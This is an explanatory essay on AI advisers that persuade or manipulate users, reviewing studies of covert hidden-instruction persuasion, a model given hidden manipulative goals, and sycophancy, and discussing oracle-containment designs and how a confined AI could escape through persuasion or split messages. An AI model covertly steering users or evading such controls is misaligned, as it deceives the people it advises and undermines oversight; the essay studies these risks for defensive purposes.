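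A short-lived change of mind can still have lasting results if the person acts on it. Nora's deposit would be gone even if she changed her mind about the supplier the next day. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which models persuaded participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. In one comparison, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked with professional canvassers.

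### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The participants in these experiments had been paid to discuss the subject on which the model was meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested their own chatbot in conditions closer to ordinary use. The main experiment involved 3,160 registered voters in three US states who had already used the chatbot for four weeks.

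For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group used an unmodified assistant. A third did too, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

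The assistant rarely had a chance to persuade anyone. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy.

This is good evidence about a political subject that users seldom raise, but it is less reassuring about advice. Nora asks for a summary of her inbox every morning, so anyone who wants to slant what she reads about a supplier does not have to wait for her to bring the supplier up. In a side experiment closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Participants' views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101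 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

### Daily advisers and deliberate manipulators

Nobody has yet measured how years of daily advice from an AI affect a person's judgement, but a few shorter studies suggest that people become more receptive. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it over successive sessions. They also disclosed more about themselves, although the study could not establish whether the closeness caused this. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study, a measure of participants' agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while independent thinking stayed at about 7%.

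An adviser may also affect whom people ask for a second opinion. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,400 US adults, some of whom discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. An AI that flattered its users made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. None of these studies tested whether people who have come to rely on an assistant are more likely to accept harmful advice from it.

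Deliberate manipulation is hard to study because researchers are not allowed to do real harm to their participants. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, money or health, as part of nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive in another. The model could change what people believed and did, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict its success. A filter that searched answers for such tactics would therefore be a poor guide to how those answers affect people.

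A real manipulator would not have to keep the stakes low, could choose the person, the moment and a decision worth a lot of money, and would need to succeed only once. We can infer little about how often such attempts would succeed from an average shift of ten points on a political question. The published experiments also used models less capable than those now available.

### Choosing from a menu

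If designers can't make the reader immune to persuasion, they can restrict what she reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a fixed list, and as far as the designers can tell, no answer on the list could lead to its escape. Nora's assistant could be limited to three answers for each offer she receives: accept, decline, or ask for references. A misled model could still choose the wrong answer, but it could not add a flattering story about the supplier.

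Even a short menu of answers can be unsafe, since one bit is enough to tell Nora to sell her firm. Its safety depends on whether she could bear the consequences of following the worst answer on it. Asking for references would delay her by a day or two, while accepting a fraudulent offer could lose her the deposit.

Safe answers can also become dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe designers who trust any message of up to 5 bits but need 10 bits to distinguish between 1,024 possible answers. The designers might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would be safe, but together they could form a message that nobody had judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and scoring each part before asking for the next. An oracle must also gain nothing from later answers, or it could spread a harmful plan over several of them.

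Some questions are unsuitable however few answers the oracle can choose from. If an oracle is asked which share will rise most next week, investors may buy the share it names and cause the rise it predicted. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, takes away any reward for influencing the reader. Let F be a number to predict, such as a company's profit, and let o be the oracle's prediction. Usually the system shuts the oracle down without a reward, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, and at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true value of F, and scores the prediction automatically. With one common scoring rule, the reward is

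R = −I × (F − o)²,

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise.

When people read the answer, I is 0 and the reward is zero whatever they do, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading them. The answer affects the reward only when nobody reads it, so the best answer is the average value F would have if nobody saw a prediction. People can still use this answer, because the oracle must give it before knowing whether anyone will read it.

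Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their model, a company whose profit would have been 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicts 6, because investors and customers respond. The published rule is 70% of the original profit plus 60% of the prediction. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict the original 6. An oracle scored on its published predictions would do best to announce 10.5, since that prediction makes itself true:

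0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

A counterfactual oracle could tell Nora when her cash would run out if she received no warning, which she needs to know to prevent it. But the scoring works only if some predictions stay hidden, and in those cases she would get no warning.

The design suits questions whose answers a computer can later score against events, which rules out summarizing an inbox. If the question is about a medical treatment, someone would have to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer was hidden. The scoring system must also resist tampering, and training must produce a system that actually pursues this reward. Even then, the design removes only the oracle's own motive to mislead, and misleading figures from a stranger could still distort its prediction.

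### Proofs that a computer checks

Another approach is to let the system write output of any length, but accept the result only if a computer can verify it. In 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to a blog post that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter, the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

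When Lean has checked a proof, a reader can rely on it without following the argument or knowing anything about the system that wrote it. Persuasive writing can't make Lean accept an invalid step. The reader still has to trust Lean, which becomes part of the trusted computing base.

She must still find out whether Lean checked the statement she had in mind. The conjecture concerns formulas called low-degree polynomials, which turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. It states roughly that, unless the result hardly varies, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. "Substantial" means that the guaranteed influence may shrink as the degree of the formula rises, but only at a polynomial rate. Mathematicians had already proved a weaker version that lets it shrink exponentially. If someone wrote the weaker version into Lean by mistake, Lean would correctly accept a proof of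 a known result.

Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. People also have to work out what the result means, and Clark thinks AI systems are starting to produce results faster than people can make sense of them.

Most advice can't be stated formally enough for a program to check. A program can compare Tom's delivery date with the order record, or check that a sentence quoted in a summary appears in the email, but it can't confirm that the summary includes everything important or that the stranger's offer is good.

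### Accountability instead of confinement

Human advisers influence us too. Nora's accountant could ruin her firm with one bad recommendation, but nobody suggests limiting him to a fixed list of answers. A client can sue him, a professional body can discipline him, and Nora can ask another accountant. On this view, confinement is the wrong model for advice, and the companies that supply AI advisers should be held accountable for them in the same way.

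In some respects, an AI adviser is easier to hold to account than a person. Its provider can keep every answer and the input that produced it. Investigators can rerun the model without the stranger's email and see how the advice changes, which nobody can do with an accountant. Velez and colleagues also point out that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much political effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. One obvious case came in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

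Accountability works less well if nobody notices the bad advice. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Lampson's customers were in the same position, because a leak gave them no sign that anything was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on the people who build and deploy the models.

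The law can also apply too late. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They argue that before releasing a model, developers should also test it for attempts at manipulation, whether or not the attempts succeed.

A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from another copy of the same model, because both copies are likely to make the same mistake, while two accountants tend to make different ones. The copies may also make that mistake for thousands of clients on the same day. If Nora doubts the summary, she will learn more by opening the stranger's email or calling one of his customers than by asking the assistant again.

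Finally, liability mostly compensates people after they are harmed. That may be enough for a lost deposit, if Nora can show that the summary misled her and that the provider is legally responsible. But compensation would not be enough if an oracle escaped human control by persuading people, because the damage might be impossible to undo.
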